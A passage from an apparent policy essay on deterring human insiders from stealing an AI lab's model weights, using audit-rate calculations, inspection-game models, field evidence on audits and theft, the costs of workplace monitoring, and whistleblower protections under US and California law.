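With 60 people to audit, the lab could deter a prepaid bribe of $7.8 million, a tenth of GPT-4's training cost. No audit rate could deter that bribe while each person faced at most one audit a year. Reducing the number of people below 60 brings little further benefit, because the lab punishes only 80 per cent of the thieves it finds, however often it audits.

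A smaller group is also less likely to include someone the threat can't deter. If each person has a 1 per cent chance a year of receiving an offer too large to refuse, the chance that at least one person receives such an offer in a year is 87 per cent in a group of 200, 45 per cent in a group of 60 and 18 per cent in a group of 20.

Cutting access can disrupt research, since many research tools need the weights. The lab could match the deterrent in the second row by auditing all 200 people every year, for an extra $4 million. Removing access for 80 people instead is cheaper if each of them loses less than $50,000 worth of work a year. Many staff who have access for convenience would probably lose less than that, while a researcher who studies the model's internals might lose far more.

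### Hiding who has access

A buyer also has to know whom to bribe. *Managing the Weakest Link* (Laszka, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) models a manager who must share a secret with *k* of *N* employees, and a spy who can bribe one employee without knowing who has the secret. Each employee has a price, which the spy knows only roughly. In the simplest version, employee *i*'s price is equally likely to lie anywhere between a lower limit and an upper limit *h*ᵢ.

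If the secret is worth *S* to the spy and the manager shares it with employee *i* with probability *a*ᵢ, a bribe large enough to be sure of success earns the spy *a*ᵢ*S* − *h*ᵢ on average. Laszka and colleagues showed that smaller bribes do no better. Bribery therefore never pays if the manager keeps every *a*ᵢ at or below *h*ᵢ/*S*. Because the probabilities add up to *k*, the manager can make bribery unprofitable for every employee whenever

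*k* < (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*ₙ)/*S*.

Suppose that each person's price at the hypothetical lab is at most $4.032 million, the expected penalty, and that the weights are worth $78 million to a buyer. Across all 200 people, these upper limits add up to $806 million, or 10.3 times the value of the weights, so the lab could safely share the weights with ten people drawn secretly from the 200. At the upper limit, a buyer would be paying about $4 million for a 5 per cent chance of getting the weights, and that chance is worth only $3.9 million on average.

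If more people need the secret than this limit allows, the manager should give every employee some chance of being chosen. If the manager picked only the most trustworthy people, the spy would know whom to approach.

Secrecy can probably protect weights less than it does in the model, where the spy loses the bribe if the employee turns out not to know the secret. A real buyer can ask for proof or pay on delivery. Colleagues, job titles and published papers also reveal who works with an AI model. And if the lab audited only the ten people with access, its list of audits would identify them. Secrecy may be more practical for short tasks. If 20 people are qualified to copy the weights to a new data centre, the lab can pick two of them at random on the morning of the transfer, which gives a recruiter little time to find out who was picked.

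### Checking those who run the monitoring

The people who run the monitoring are harder to deter because they know what it misses and may be able to alter its records. Suppose audits would detect only 30 per cent of their thefts instead of 70. Even if the lab audited them every year, their expected penalty would be 0.3 × 0.8 × $12 million, or $2.88 million, which is too small to deter a $4 million theft.

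Insiders may be able to act through other people's accounts. Laszka and colleagues cite an investigation of 23 insider attacks, only 43 per cent of which involved the insider's own username and password. Some audits should therefore start with a file rather than a person, and trace every account that opened it.

A security specialist quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Who should be on an insider risk team?* recommends that the team's procedures include audits of the team itself. Another suggests that the team include representatives of the groups with the most access. Those representatives can explain what normal work looks like, but they shouldn't learn the detection rules, because the rules are meant to detect theft by them too.

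A lab can divide the work so that nobody who can read the weights can also run or change the logs. It can send a second copy of the logs to a small team that reports to the board and has no access to the weights. That team would audit all the monitoring staff every year and test them with staged thefts. The monitoring staff could audit the second team using records that team doesn't control. To steal the weights and hide the evidence, a buyer would then need at least three accomplices, one with access to the weights and one in each team that holds the logs. If each has to be paid $4.032 million, three would cost about $12.1 million.

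### Making a theft take longer

Continuous monitoring can catch a theft in progress, and it has more chances to do so if the theft is slow. If monitoring has the same independent chance *q* of noticing a theft each day, its chance of noticing one that lasts *n* days is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

When *q* is 1 per cent, the cumulative chance is 45 per cent over 60 days but just under 10 per cent over ten. Limits on how much data can leave the lab therefore strengthen deterrence as well as prevention. If a compressed copy of the weights takes up 100 gigabytes, one person limited to 1.7 gigabytes a day would need about 60 days to steal it. RAND suggests a far stricter limit of one gigabyte a month for approved researchers.

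The next table adds this monitoring to the hypothetical lab's usual audits. It assumes that interrupting a transfer leaves the thief with nothing to sell, and that the lab punishes 80 per cent of the thieves it finds by either method.

| Length of the theft | Chance that monitoring interrupts it | Thief's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours | Almost none | $32,000 |
| 10 days | 10% | $0.9 million |
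| 60 days | 45% | $4.4 million |

Slowing the theft so that it takes 60 days improves the lab's margin more than a hundredfold, partly because an interrupted thief loses the gain and also incurs the penalty.

The timing of detection matters even more to the lab than to the thief, because the lab can't recall a finished copy. If a theft takes 60 days, a lab that detects it on day 59 can still keep its weights, but by day 61 it can only punish the thief. A lab that reviews its logs once a month should therefore set its output limit so that a theft would take several months. A lab that can't make a theft take more than a few hours needs automatic alerts that block the transfer. Even with 60 days of monitoring, an insider who isn't deterred has a 55 per cent chance of finishing.

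The calculation is too optimistic if slower thefts are harder to notice. Suppose that cutting the output limit from ten gigabytes a day to one also cut the daily chance of detection from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. A 100-gigabyte theft would take 100 days instead of ten, but the overall chance of detecting it would still be about 10 per cent. The limit helps only if even a small transfer looks unusual, for example because most accounts have no reason to send any weights out.

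The chances of detection on different days may not be independent either. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the thief has found a route the monitoring can't detect, the overall chance of detection can't exceed 50 per cent, however long the theft lasts. Staged thefts that last for weeks can show whether the chance of detection rises with time.

### Random checks and the danger of a fixed quota

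A lab must also decide whether staff should know when checks will happen. The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods, and an opponent who can count the inspections. Each inspection catches only a violation that happens in the same period. A bag search at the door works this way, because it can't find a drive that left the building last month.

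Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended the game to opponents who may violate several times for different rewards, such as someone diverting nuclear material in stages until there is enough for a bomb. With *n* periods and *m* inspections left, the inspector should inspect in the next period with probability

*s*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1)/*s*(*n*, *m*),

where *s*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of *C*(*n*, *i*)*b*ᵐ⁻ⁱ for *i* from 0 to *m*. Here *C*(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* periods out of *n*, and *b* is the violator's net loss if caught, divided by the reward for succeeding. The best rate doesn't depend on whether earlier violations went undetected, so an inspector can follow it without knowing whether anything is already missing.

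At the hypothetical lab, a thief caught for one theft keeps the gain but always pays the penalty, for a net loss of $8 million, so *b* is 2. The table shows what an insider could expect from one theft in a year with 12 monthly periods, if each search is certain to catch a theft in that month.

| Searches in the year | Chance of a search in the first month | Expected profit if the insider can count searches | Expected profit from stealing if the insider can't |
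|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | $3.14 million | $3 million |
| 3 | 20% | $1.62 million | $1 million |
| 6 | 31% | $0.24 million | −$2 million |

The last column assumes that the lab chooses the months at random and that the insider never learns whether a search has happened. Under those assumptions, four searches a year deter theft. An insider who can count the searches still profits on average from stealing when there are six a year, because stealing is safe for the rest of the year once the lab has used them all. Von Stengel showed that if the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the opponent behaves legally while any inspections remain and violates only after they run out.

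A lab should therefore never let a check lower someone's chance of being checked again. For log audits, the hypothetical lab could draw ten of its 200 people at random from the full list every month. Someone audited in March would then have the same 5 per cent chance in April as everyone else. This method can take longer to reach a thief, who has a 46 per cent chance of being audited within 12 months of a theft and a 60 per cent chance within 18 months. The lab has to keep its logs for at least 18 months, and may need a few more audits to make up for the delay.

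### When predictable checks are better

Staff notice when a predictable check doesn't happen. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) models an inspector who can't commit to a schedule and an employee whose private effort affects whether a system stays in good order. The inspector can quietly skip a random check, but the employee spots a missed fixed-interval check at once and stops making an effort, which gives the inspector a strong reason to turn up. The best arrangement in this model uses fixed intervals, and randomness brings the inspector no benefit. If the inspector can commit to a schedule, however, random checks cost less.

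The employee in this model also reports problems and pays a smaller fine for reporting them early. The smaller fine suits an engineer who finds that a storage folder has the wrong permissions better than it suits an employee who steals weights, because reporting the theft can't restore control of them.

How long the evidence lasts also matters. In Achim and Knoepfle's model, a problem may disappear before the next check. When problems come and go very quickly, predictable checks have to be close together, and their cost grows without limit as this happens faster. For example, an employee can delete an unapproved copy from a laptop the night before a scheduled inspection, but an entry in a log that nobody can edit will still be there whenever the auditor arrives.

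Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, compared random and periodic inspections by a regulator that can commit to an inspection policy in advance. In their model, firms want a good reputation, and the regulator learns a firm's quality only by inspecting it. If the regulator mainly wants to give firms an incentive, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. If it mainly wants information, it should inspect at regular intervals, because it learns little by inspecting a firm again soon after the last inspection. If it wants both, it should leave each firm uninspected for a fixed period, then inspect some firms immediately and put the others in a pool for random inspections.

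A period without inspections would be dangerous for model weights. The firms in that model can recover from a lapse, but an insider who steals the weights during such a period does permanent damage. Checks meant to deter theft should therefore leave no gaps of this kind. Regular reviews are better suited to cases where the lab mainly wants information, such as whether the logging system still works or who still needs access.

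Random checks are more credible if the people who schedule them don't bear their cost. Achim and Knoepfle cite German banking supervision, where the European Central Bank or the national regulator schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The hypothetical lab's monthly draw also makes checks more credible if the lab publishes its audit totals, because staff can then tell whether all ten audits took place.

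The lab should audit employees when they leave, and tell them in advance that it will. If it examines the last year of logs before releasing deferred stock, and the logs are complete, an employee can't avoid the audit by choosing a convenient week to steal. The lab should still keep its random audits, because someone planning to flee may not wait for the exit audit.

### Auditing past offenders more often

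A lab could also use the results of earlier audits. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the American environmental regulator rarely pursued the violations it found and expected penalties were small, yet firms complied a significant portion of the time. In *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988), Winston Harrington explained this by proposing that a regulator can divide firms into two groups and treat one more severely. Firms then comply partly to leave the severe group or stay out of it.

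The same idea could work for small breaches at a lab. Suppose a forbidden shortcut saves an engineer $5,000 a year and the largest fine the lab can impose is $6,000. Engineers in the ordinary group have a 30 per cent chance of an audit each year. The lab moves anyone it catches to a watched group, where the chance is 60 per cent, and a clean audit there returns them to the ordinary group. Assume every audit of an engineer who takes the shortcut finds it and leads to the full fine. The expected fines are then $1,800 and $3,600, both less than the $5,000 saved, so neither alone would deter the shortcut. But an engineer who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year will comply while in the watched group, because the chance of returning to the ordinary group is worth more than the net gain from another year of shortcuts.

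That engineer goes back to taking shortcuts after leaving the watched group, so they comply for only a third of their career. This may be acceptable for minor breaches but not for theft, because an employee needs to steal the weights only once. The theft may also be their first offence, so there may be no earlier record to act on.

In *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, Friesen (2001) found a cheaper version of Harrington's scheme, in which the regulator moves firms into the target group at random and lets them out only after an inspection shows that they are complying. This version fits an AI lab better because an employee can enter the target group without having been caught. The lab still has to deter theft in the ordinary group, so it can't save money by auditing that group less often than deterrence requires.

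Past findings can mislead a lab about where to look next. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an inspector who faces a risk that rises and falls, and who learns about it only by inspecting. An inspector who stops checking whatever currently looks safe won't notice when it becomes dangerous, and in the model does no better in the long run than one who ignores the data. The inspector does better by continuing to check targets that look safe, partly to learn whether they are still safe.

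The hypothetical lab might therefore use 100 of its 120 audits where past findings suggest the most risk and choose the other 20 at random from everyone, as long as the combined rates still deter each group. It should also keep its risk scores secret. In Che and colleagues' model, using past data gives no advantage if the people being inspected can see the same data, because they can then work out how closely the inspector is watching them.

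## Evidence from audits and penalties in other settings

The calculations so far assume that employees respond to the chance and size of a punishment. No experiment has tested this assumption on theft of model weights, and a single lab could hardly run one. Suppose employees steal at 0.7 per cent a year, the rate at which audits are just worthwhile for the hypothetical lab. Researchers would need more than 40,000 employee-years of data, half of them under heavier auditing, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 30 per cent fall in that rate. A lab of 200 people would take about 200 years to produce that much data, even if the researchers learned of every theft.

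The closest evidence comes from street crime, public works, restaurants and surveys of office staff. *Deterrence* (2017), by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, describes three ways punishment can reduce crime. The threat can discourage people from offending, prison can keep offenders away from victims, and the experience of punishment can change what offenders do afterwards. Only the threat can prevent someone's first theft of weights, so a lab learns little from a study in which crime fell because offenders were in prison. A lab can't expect much from the experience of punishment either, since Nagin concludes that prison leaves reoffending unchanged or slightly increases it compared with sanctions such as probation.

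### Certainty and severity

In research on crime, Nagin, restating his 2013 review, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Chalfin and McCrary (2017), in *Criminal Deterrence*, found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive legal jobs, but far less that it responds to harsher sanctions. These findings don't support the simplest version of Becker's model, in which equal percentage rises in *p* and *F* deter equally.

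Nagin considers five studies of imprisonment convincing.

| Threat | Result |
|---|---|
| A short but imminent jail term for people who don't pay court fines | A substantial deterrent effect |
| 25 years or more for a third serious felony in California | Arrests about 20 per cent lower among people with two such convictions than among similar people with one |
| Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia | No apparent effect |
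| Adult courts instead of juvenile ones from the age of 18 in Florida | A very small fall in offending, statistically indistinguishable from none |
| Adult courts, in a national survey of young men | The perceived chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, with no convincing change in self-reported crime |

He infers that a short sentence deters much more than no sentence, but that adding years to a long sentence deters little more. This is another reason for a lab not to rely on statutory maximums. With the dollar values assumed for the hypothetical lab, increasing the sentence from one year to ten would raise the penalty from $12 million to $17.8 million, but the studies suggest that employees might barely respond.

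The studies provide much less evidence about the rest of the penalty. Two thirds of it is unvested stock, and none of the five studies tested whether people respond to losing $8 million instead of $4 million. Their subjects were also mostly teenagers and people with criminal records. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), which summarises Chalfin and McCrary's review, suggests that severity may matter less to repeat offenders because they have already suffered the informal consequences of being labelled a criminal. An engineer with a clean record and a well-paid career still has those consequences to fear.

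Informal consequences, such as lost friends and reputation, can also make detection more valuable than punishment. Nagin notes that they may far exceed the formal sanction and may begin with the arrest. Suppose a thief at the hypothetical lab loses the $2.5 million career as soon as an audit finds the theft, because other people hear about it, but loses the other $9.5 million only if a sanction follows. The expected penalty is then 0.42 × $2.5 million + 0.336 × $9.5 million = $4.24 million. Raising the detection chance *d* from 0.7 to 0.8 would add $606,000 to it. Raising the sanction chance *s* from 0.8 to 0.914 would raise *p* equally but add only $456,000.

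Nagin's evidence on certainty is almost entirely about the chance of being caught. It doesn't establish whether punishing a larger share of those caught would deter others. But that doesn't mean a lab can let thieves off. Nagin points out that certainty worked in the study of court fines because it led to something unpleasant.

Most of the evidence comes from policing. In one randomised experiment, doubling patrols in high-crime spots reduced calls about crime by 6 to 13 per cent. Nagin thinks the police deter crime mainly by being visible before a crime happens, and he doubts that better investigations make offenders much more likely to be caught. This seems to favour controls that an employee encounters while copying a file more than audits months later. But police investigations often fail because the culprit has left the scene before anyone calls, whereas a lab with complete logs can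 still trace a transfer long afterwards.

Visible policing also affects some crimes more than others. In September 1944, German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the whole Danish police force. Robbery rose sharply, but crimes like fraud were less affected. Theft of weights is closer to fraud because a trusted person commits it out of public view. A lab therefore shouldn't expect results from street patrols to apply to its audits.

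### What offenders know about the risk

In a 2024 review, the American research company NSI concludes that perceived risk influences behaviour most and often differs greatly from the actual risk. The US Office of Justice Programs says that harsher sentences fail to deter partly because offenders do not know the penalties.

A lab can correct that ignorance more easily than a government can, because it knows whom it wants to deter and can speak to all of them. Mapping Ignorance relays an argument by Steven Durlauf and Nagin that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so when they think detection is very unlikely, a slight increase in that estimate may change their behaviour a lot. The survey of young men is a reason not to rely on this effect, since their perceived risk of jail rose without any clear change in what they did.

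### Announced audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested how announcing audits affected officials handling public money. His experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a road with a government grant, typically of about $8,800. Normally each project had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. In 283 villages chosen at random, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

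After construction, engineers dug ten small holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so Olken built four short test roads to measure the losses that occur without theft.

The share of reported road spending that was missing was 27.7 per cent in villages without the audit threat and 19.2 per cent in villages expecting an audit, about 30 per cent less. Estimates of the fall ranged from about five to nine percentage points depending on the analysis, and the smallest could be due to chance.

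This evidence isolates deterrence unusually well because the engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so those audits could not have corrected the accounts or removed dishonest officials. Olken also had auditors visit one village in each subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real. Those villages did about as well as villages still waiting for their first visit, which suggests that the threat of an audit, rather than the auditors' corrections, reduced theft.

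Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost 20 per cent of the money went missing, probably because punishment remained unlikely. Auditors reported a problem in 90 per cent of the villages they visited, but it was usually a breach of procedure, such as a missing receipt, which could not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. In the lab's terms, *a* was 1 but *d* and *s* were low. The threat of an audit had the most effect on village heads who faced an election within two years, because they had more to lose from exposure. Olken estimated that audits would cut their missing spending to about 6 per cent. This fits the deterrence formula, in which a higher audit rate achieves more when the penalty is larger.

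A 30 per cent reduction in theft is a success for village roads, since the public gets a better road when officials steal a little less sand, but it is much less useful for model weights. At the hypothetical lab's equilibrium theft rate, 30 per cent fewer thefts would reduce the yearly chance of losing the weights from 76 per cent to 63 per cent. Olken's result is evidence that audits can change behaviour, but not that they would deter every one of 200 people.

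Some officials may also have switched to giving jobs to relatives, which the auditors didn't check. Officials' relatives got more project jobs in villages facing audits, though officials may have trusted their relatives to work harder. Similarly, if an AI lab audited only access to weights, an employee might sell research ideas instead.

Olken also tried to recruit ordinary villagers as monitors. Sending out hundreds of invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent at the meetings where officials accounted for the money, but had little effect on total missing spending. Anonymous comment forms helped only where schools distributed them, which kept village officials from steering the forms towards their own supporters. A lab that relies on colleagues' tips should likewise make sure that the people it might need to investigate don't control the reporting channel.

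### How past audits change expectations in Brazil

The villages in Olken's study were told their chance of being audited, whereas Brazilian mayors have had to infer theirs partly from experience. Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has chosen municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to examine how they spent federal money. By February 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once.

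*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities in their first audit with others that had been audited before. A lottery chose both groups, and both faced the same chance of a new audit, so any difference in corruption should come from the earlier audit. Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in the previously audited municipalities.

Avis and colleagues think the first audit reduced corruption because mayors came to expect more trouble if they stole, rather than because voters removed corrupt mayors. Mayors could work out the odds of being audited in any one lottery, but they didn't know how many lotteries would follow, so an audit could raise their estimate of the future risk. News of audits elsewhere had a similar effect. In places with local media, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent after each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality.

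To separate the explanations, the researchers estimated a model of mayors' decisions. In the model, 72 per cent of the fall comes from fear of legal and other consequences unrelated to elections, and much less from voters choosing better mayors. The exact share depends on the model's assumptions, but they also found that an audit made later legal action 20 per cent more likely, so mayors had reason to fear it.

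The same model predicts that a 10 per cent increase in legal costs would reduce corruption by 9.8 per cent. The same increase in the audit probability would reduce it by 14.6 per cent among first-term mayors and 9.3 per cent among second-term ones. Severity therefore looks much more effective here than in the research on street crime, perhaps because mayors, like engineers, have careers to lose. But the model assumes that mayors weigh the expected consequences of being caught, so its results were bound to show some effect of severity.

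Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig that more closely resembles a lab's choice of how often to audit. In May 2009 Brazil's audit office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later, which raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points. The share of local purchasing that involved waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. So raising the audit rate can have a visible effect even when many go unaudited, at least while people know about the increase. In Puerto Rico, by contrast, audit reports released just before elections reduced corruption only temporarily. Politicians there could predict the audits, unlike those in Brazil, which were assigned by lottery.

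If beliefs cause much of the effect, publishing the true audit rate can weaken deterrence as well as strengthen it. Avis and colleagues' simulations suggest that giving mayors more information about nearby audits would have only a modest effect, because some would learn that they had overestimated the risk. Suppose an employee at the hypothetical lab could gain $5 million by stealing the weights and thinks the lab audits 80 per cent of its staff each year. The employee expects a penalty of $5.38 million and stays honest. If they learned that the true rate was 60 per cent, they would expect a penalty of $4.03 million and have a reason to steal. To keep deterring this employee, the lab would need to raise its audit rate to about 75 per cent before publishing it.

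Lab employees also have less evidence to learn from than mayors, who could read hundreds of published audit reports. Employees may never see a colleague caught stealing weights, and if they do, the weights may already have left the lab. A lab therefore has to build its reputation on other things employees can observe, such as how quickly it finds staged thefts and how it responds to smaller breaches.

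### Monitoring waiters and call-centre staff

Records from private employers give a closer comparison. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 American restaurants from five chains as they adopted software that detects theft by waiters, such as pocketing a customer's cash and then cancelling the sale. The software sent managers a weekly report naming the staff responsible for the most blatant cases. Restaurants got the software at different times, depending on the installers' travel schedule, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had it with those still waiting.

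Flagged theft fell by 22 per cent, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7 per cent. Either the waiters worked harder for tips to replace the money they had been stealing, or the software also stopped a lot of theft it didn't flag. Average tips rose slightly as a share of the bill, which fits the first explanation. Waiters could also have switched to methods the software didn't recognise, in which case the fall in flagged theft would overstate the fall in total theft.

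The researchers could track individual waiters, which let them separate deterrence from the removal of thieves. When they compared the same waiters before and after the software arrived, flagged theft still fell by five or six cents per hour. Waiters who had stolen before were more likely than others to leave, but they seldom left within two weeks of a report to management, so most probably quit by choice, and dismissals seem to have been rare. The later journal version of *Cleaning House* also concludes that changed behaviour mattered more than staff turnover.

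That monitoring worked with so little formal punishment is encouraging, but flagged theft averaged only $108 a week for a whole restaurant. An awkward conversation with a manager may outweigh a gain of that size, but it won't outweigh $4 million. Waiters also steal repeatedly, so they can learn from experience that someone is now watching. The weekly reduction in theft grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, which is consistent with gradual learning. An employee who needs to steal only once may do so before learning that anyone is watching.

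A restaurant benefits when a dishonest waiter leaves, but tighter monitoring at an AI lab might prompt a would-be thief to resign, and the penalty for theft is smallest when someone is about to leave. A lab should therefore have its exit audits ready before it announces stricter audits.

Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer, Seth Sanders and Lowell Taylor ran an earlier experiment in call centres, reported in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002). They varied the audit risk for employees who raised donations by telephone and could report pledges that nobody had made. A significant fraction of the employees cheated more when the risk was lower, as Becker's theory predicts. Many others didn't, and whether employees responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

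For small frauds, a mixed response of this kind may be good news, since many people stay honest with little monitoring. A lab has to worry about the employees whose honesty depends on monitoring, and about anyone who would steal at any audit rate. It also can't identify the honest employees by seeing who behaves well under heavy auditing, because employees who are merely deterred won't steal the weights either.

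### Surveys about security rules

Information security researchers have studied more directly whether sanctions make employees follow their employer's rules, but mostly through questionnaires. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies, with 10,547 observations in total. Employees who expected more severe, more certain or quicker sanctions tended to report more compliance. Informal sanctions, such as losing a manager's respect, were linked to compliance about as strongly as formal ones.

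Some of the studies described an imaginary employee breaking a rule and asked people whether they would do the same. Others asked people about their own workplace, but often about what they intended to do, such as comply with company policy or change a password within a week. Studies of actual behaviour usually relied on people to report it themselves, and an employee who is thinking about selling model weights is unlikely to admit it in a survey.

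The results are also correlations. People who care about the rules may both obey them and pay more attention to the penalties, in which case raising the penalties wouldn't make anyone else obey. Trang and Brendel excluded effects from experiments that varied the threat, so their analysis can't rule this out.

A review of 35 studies found that sanctions predicted behaviour better in malicious settings than in harmless ones, which looks promising for a lab worried about theft. However, the review classed only one study as fully malicious, so it grouped that study with others on partly malicious behaviour, such as unauthorised access. Much of the other research concerned behaviour such as forgetting to log out or browsing the web at work.

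Other meta-analyses provide less support for punishment. *Seeing the forest and the trees* combined 25 studies and found that rewards and punishments were relatively weakly linked to compliance, and that personal attitudes, norms and beliefs mattered more. *Validating a Control-Based Model of Information Security Policy Compliance* found that social pressure and self-control promoted compliance more effectively than formal controls did.

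This research is most relevant to an engineer who copies weights to an unapproved machine to save a day's work, because that engineer resembles the employees surveyed. Colleagues' disapproval may deter such a person as effectively as a lost bonus. For deliberate theft, the surveys are mainly useful as a model for a lab's own anonymous surveys of what its staff believe about *p*.

### Trade-secret laws

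The most relevant field evidence would show whether employees steal fewer secrets when the legal penalties are harsher, but research on these laws has tended to measure other things. *The economics of trade secrets* (2010), a doctoral thesis, analysed prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act from 1996 to 2008, but prosecutions are a poor guide to the number of thefts. If a tougher law reduced thefts from 100 a year to 80, while extra investigators raised the share prosecuted from 10 to 20 per cent, prosecutions would rise from 10 to 16 and the law would appear to have failed.

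Dreyfuss and Lobel (2016), in *Economic Espionage as Reality or Rhetoric*, note that Congress increased the Economic Espionage Act's penalties while investigations, indictments and convictions were also expanding. So even with a reliable count of thefts, we could not tell whether the larger penalties or the greater chance of being caught had deterred people.

American states adopted another law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, at different times. *Secrecy and Patents* used those differences in timing to study how companies protect their inventions, and found that the Act was associated with 38.6 per cent fewer patents after one year and a smaller reduction later. Companies seem to have kept more inventions secret once the law protected secrets better. It is unclear from this result whether employees became more honest, and employees have more to steal when their companies keep more secrets.

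## Limiting the harm to honest staff and whistleblowers

Monitoring and penalties meant for thieves also affect people who steal nothing. Even if the hypothetical lab can't commit to its audits and some theft continues, only about one audit in 200 catches a thief. The rest either examine innocent people or miss a theft. Honest staff need extra pay to accept the risk of a wrongful sanction, and close monitoring may make them do worse work or keep quiet about dangers.

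### How monitoring affects work and trust

If each of the hypothetical lab's 200 people produces $1 million worth of work a year, a loss of effort that cuts output by 3 per cent would cost $6 million, as much as the whole audit programme.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) reports a laboratory test of how people respond to being controlled. One player had 120 points and could give some to a second player, who received double the amount. The second player could first set a low minimum or leave the choice free. Most givers gave less when a minimum was set, and many took it as a sign of distrust. But when Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times with 476 people in *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), their results largely conflicted with the original. They still found some resentment, but it was mostly too weak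 to cancel out the benefit of control.

Evidence from workplaces is mixed too. Revenue rose by about 7 per cent in the restaurants that monitored waiters for theft. But for *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein hung curtains around production lines in a Chinese phone factory, and output rose by 10 to 15 per cent, apparently because workers used the privacy to try better methods. AI researchers also experiment a lot, so the factory may be the closer comparison.

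Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples, covering more than 23,000 workers, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2022). They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, but found that it increases stress. Workers had better attitudes when their employer monitored them openly and less intrusively. Most of this research concerns employers who measure how hard people work. A lab guarding its weights has a narrower purpose, and can log every access to them without counting keystrokes or reading private messages.

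Monitoring might encourage some misconduct. *Stripped of Agency* (Thiel et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which people who knew they were under surveillance cheated more than others, seemingly because they felt less responsible for their behaviour. The stakes were tiny compared with a $4 million bribe, so the result is more relevant to everyday shortcuts than to theft of weights.

### Stealing weights and reporting danger

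Someone who wants to warn a regulator about a dangerous model rarely needs to take its weights. A failed safety test, an internal memo or a log is usually better evidence, and a regulator who wants to examine the model can ask to test it on the lab's servers. A lab can therefore forbid all unauthorised copying of weights without preventing many warnings.

A confidentiality rule that forbids employees to disclose any non-public information does not distinguish whistleblowing from theft. An employee who emails a two-page safety memo to a regulator breaks the same rule as one who sells a terabyte of weights.

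The broad rule may deter whistleblowers more than thieves. Suppose the hypothetical lab can cancel $8 million in stock for any breach of confidentiality. A thief who hides the breach has a 0.336 chance of losing the stock, for an expected loss of $2.7 million. An employee who warns the public under their own name is already identified, so the chance is 0.8 and the expected loss is $6.4 million. The whistleblower also usually has no bribe to offset the loss.

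Silencing critics can make the weights less safe, because employees are often the first to notice weak security. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi recalls the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to its board. OpenAI has said his concerns did not lead to his departure.

### Legal protections

American trade-secret law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)) lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a sealed court filing. An employee who sues over retaliation can give the secret to their lawyer and use it in court under similar conditions.

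The whistleblower immunity in §1833 covers criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law, but it doesn't prohibit an employer from firing the whistleblower. It also doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, or disclosures to journalists or independent researchers. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833* adds that the immunity doesn't excuse unlawful acts such as gaining unauthorised access to material. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee under the federal trade-secret statute.

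California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by protecting some warnings about lawful conduct. Under the Labor Code text published by FindLaw, a developer of frontier models can't punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information. They can report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list doesn't include the press or outside safety groups.

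The threshold for a catastrophic risk is high, since it must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026). It is also unclear exactly who qualifies for protection. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects every employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. Legislators removed contractors from the protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

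Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the developer must update the person who reported a concern every month and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter.

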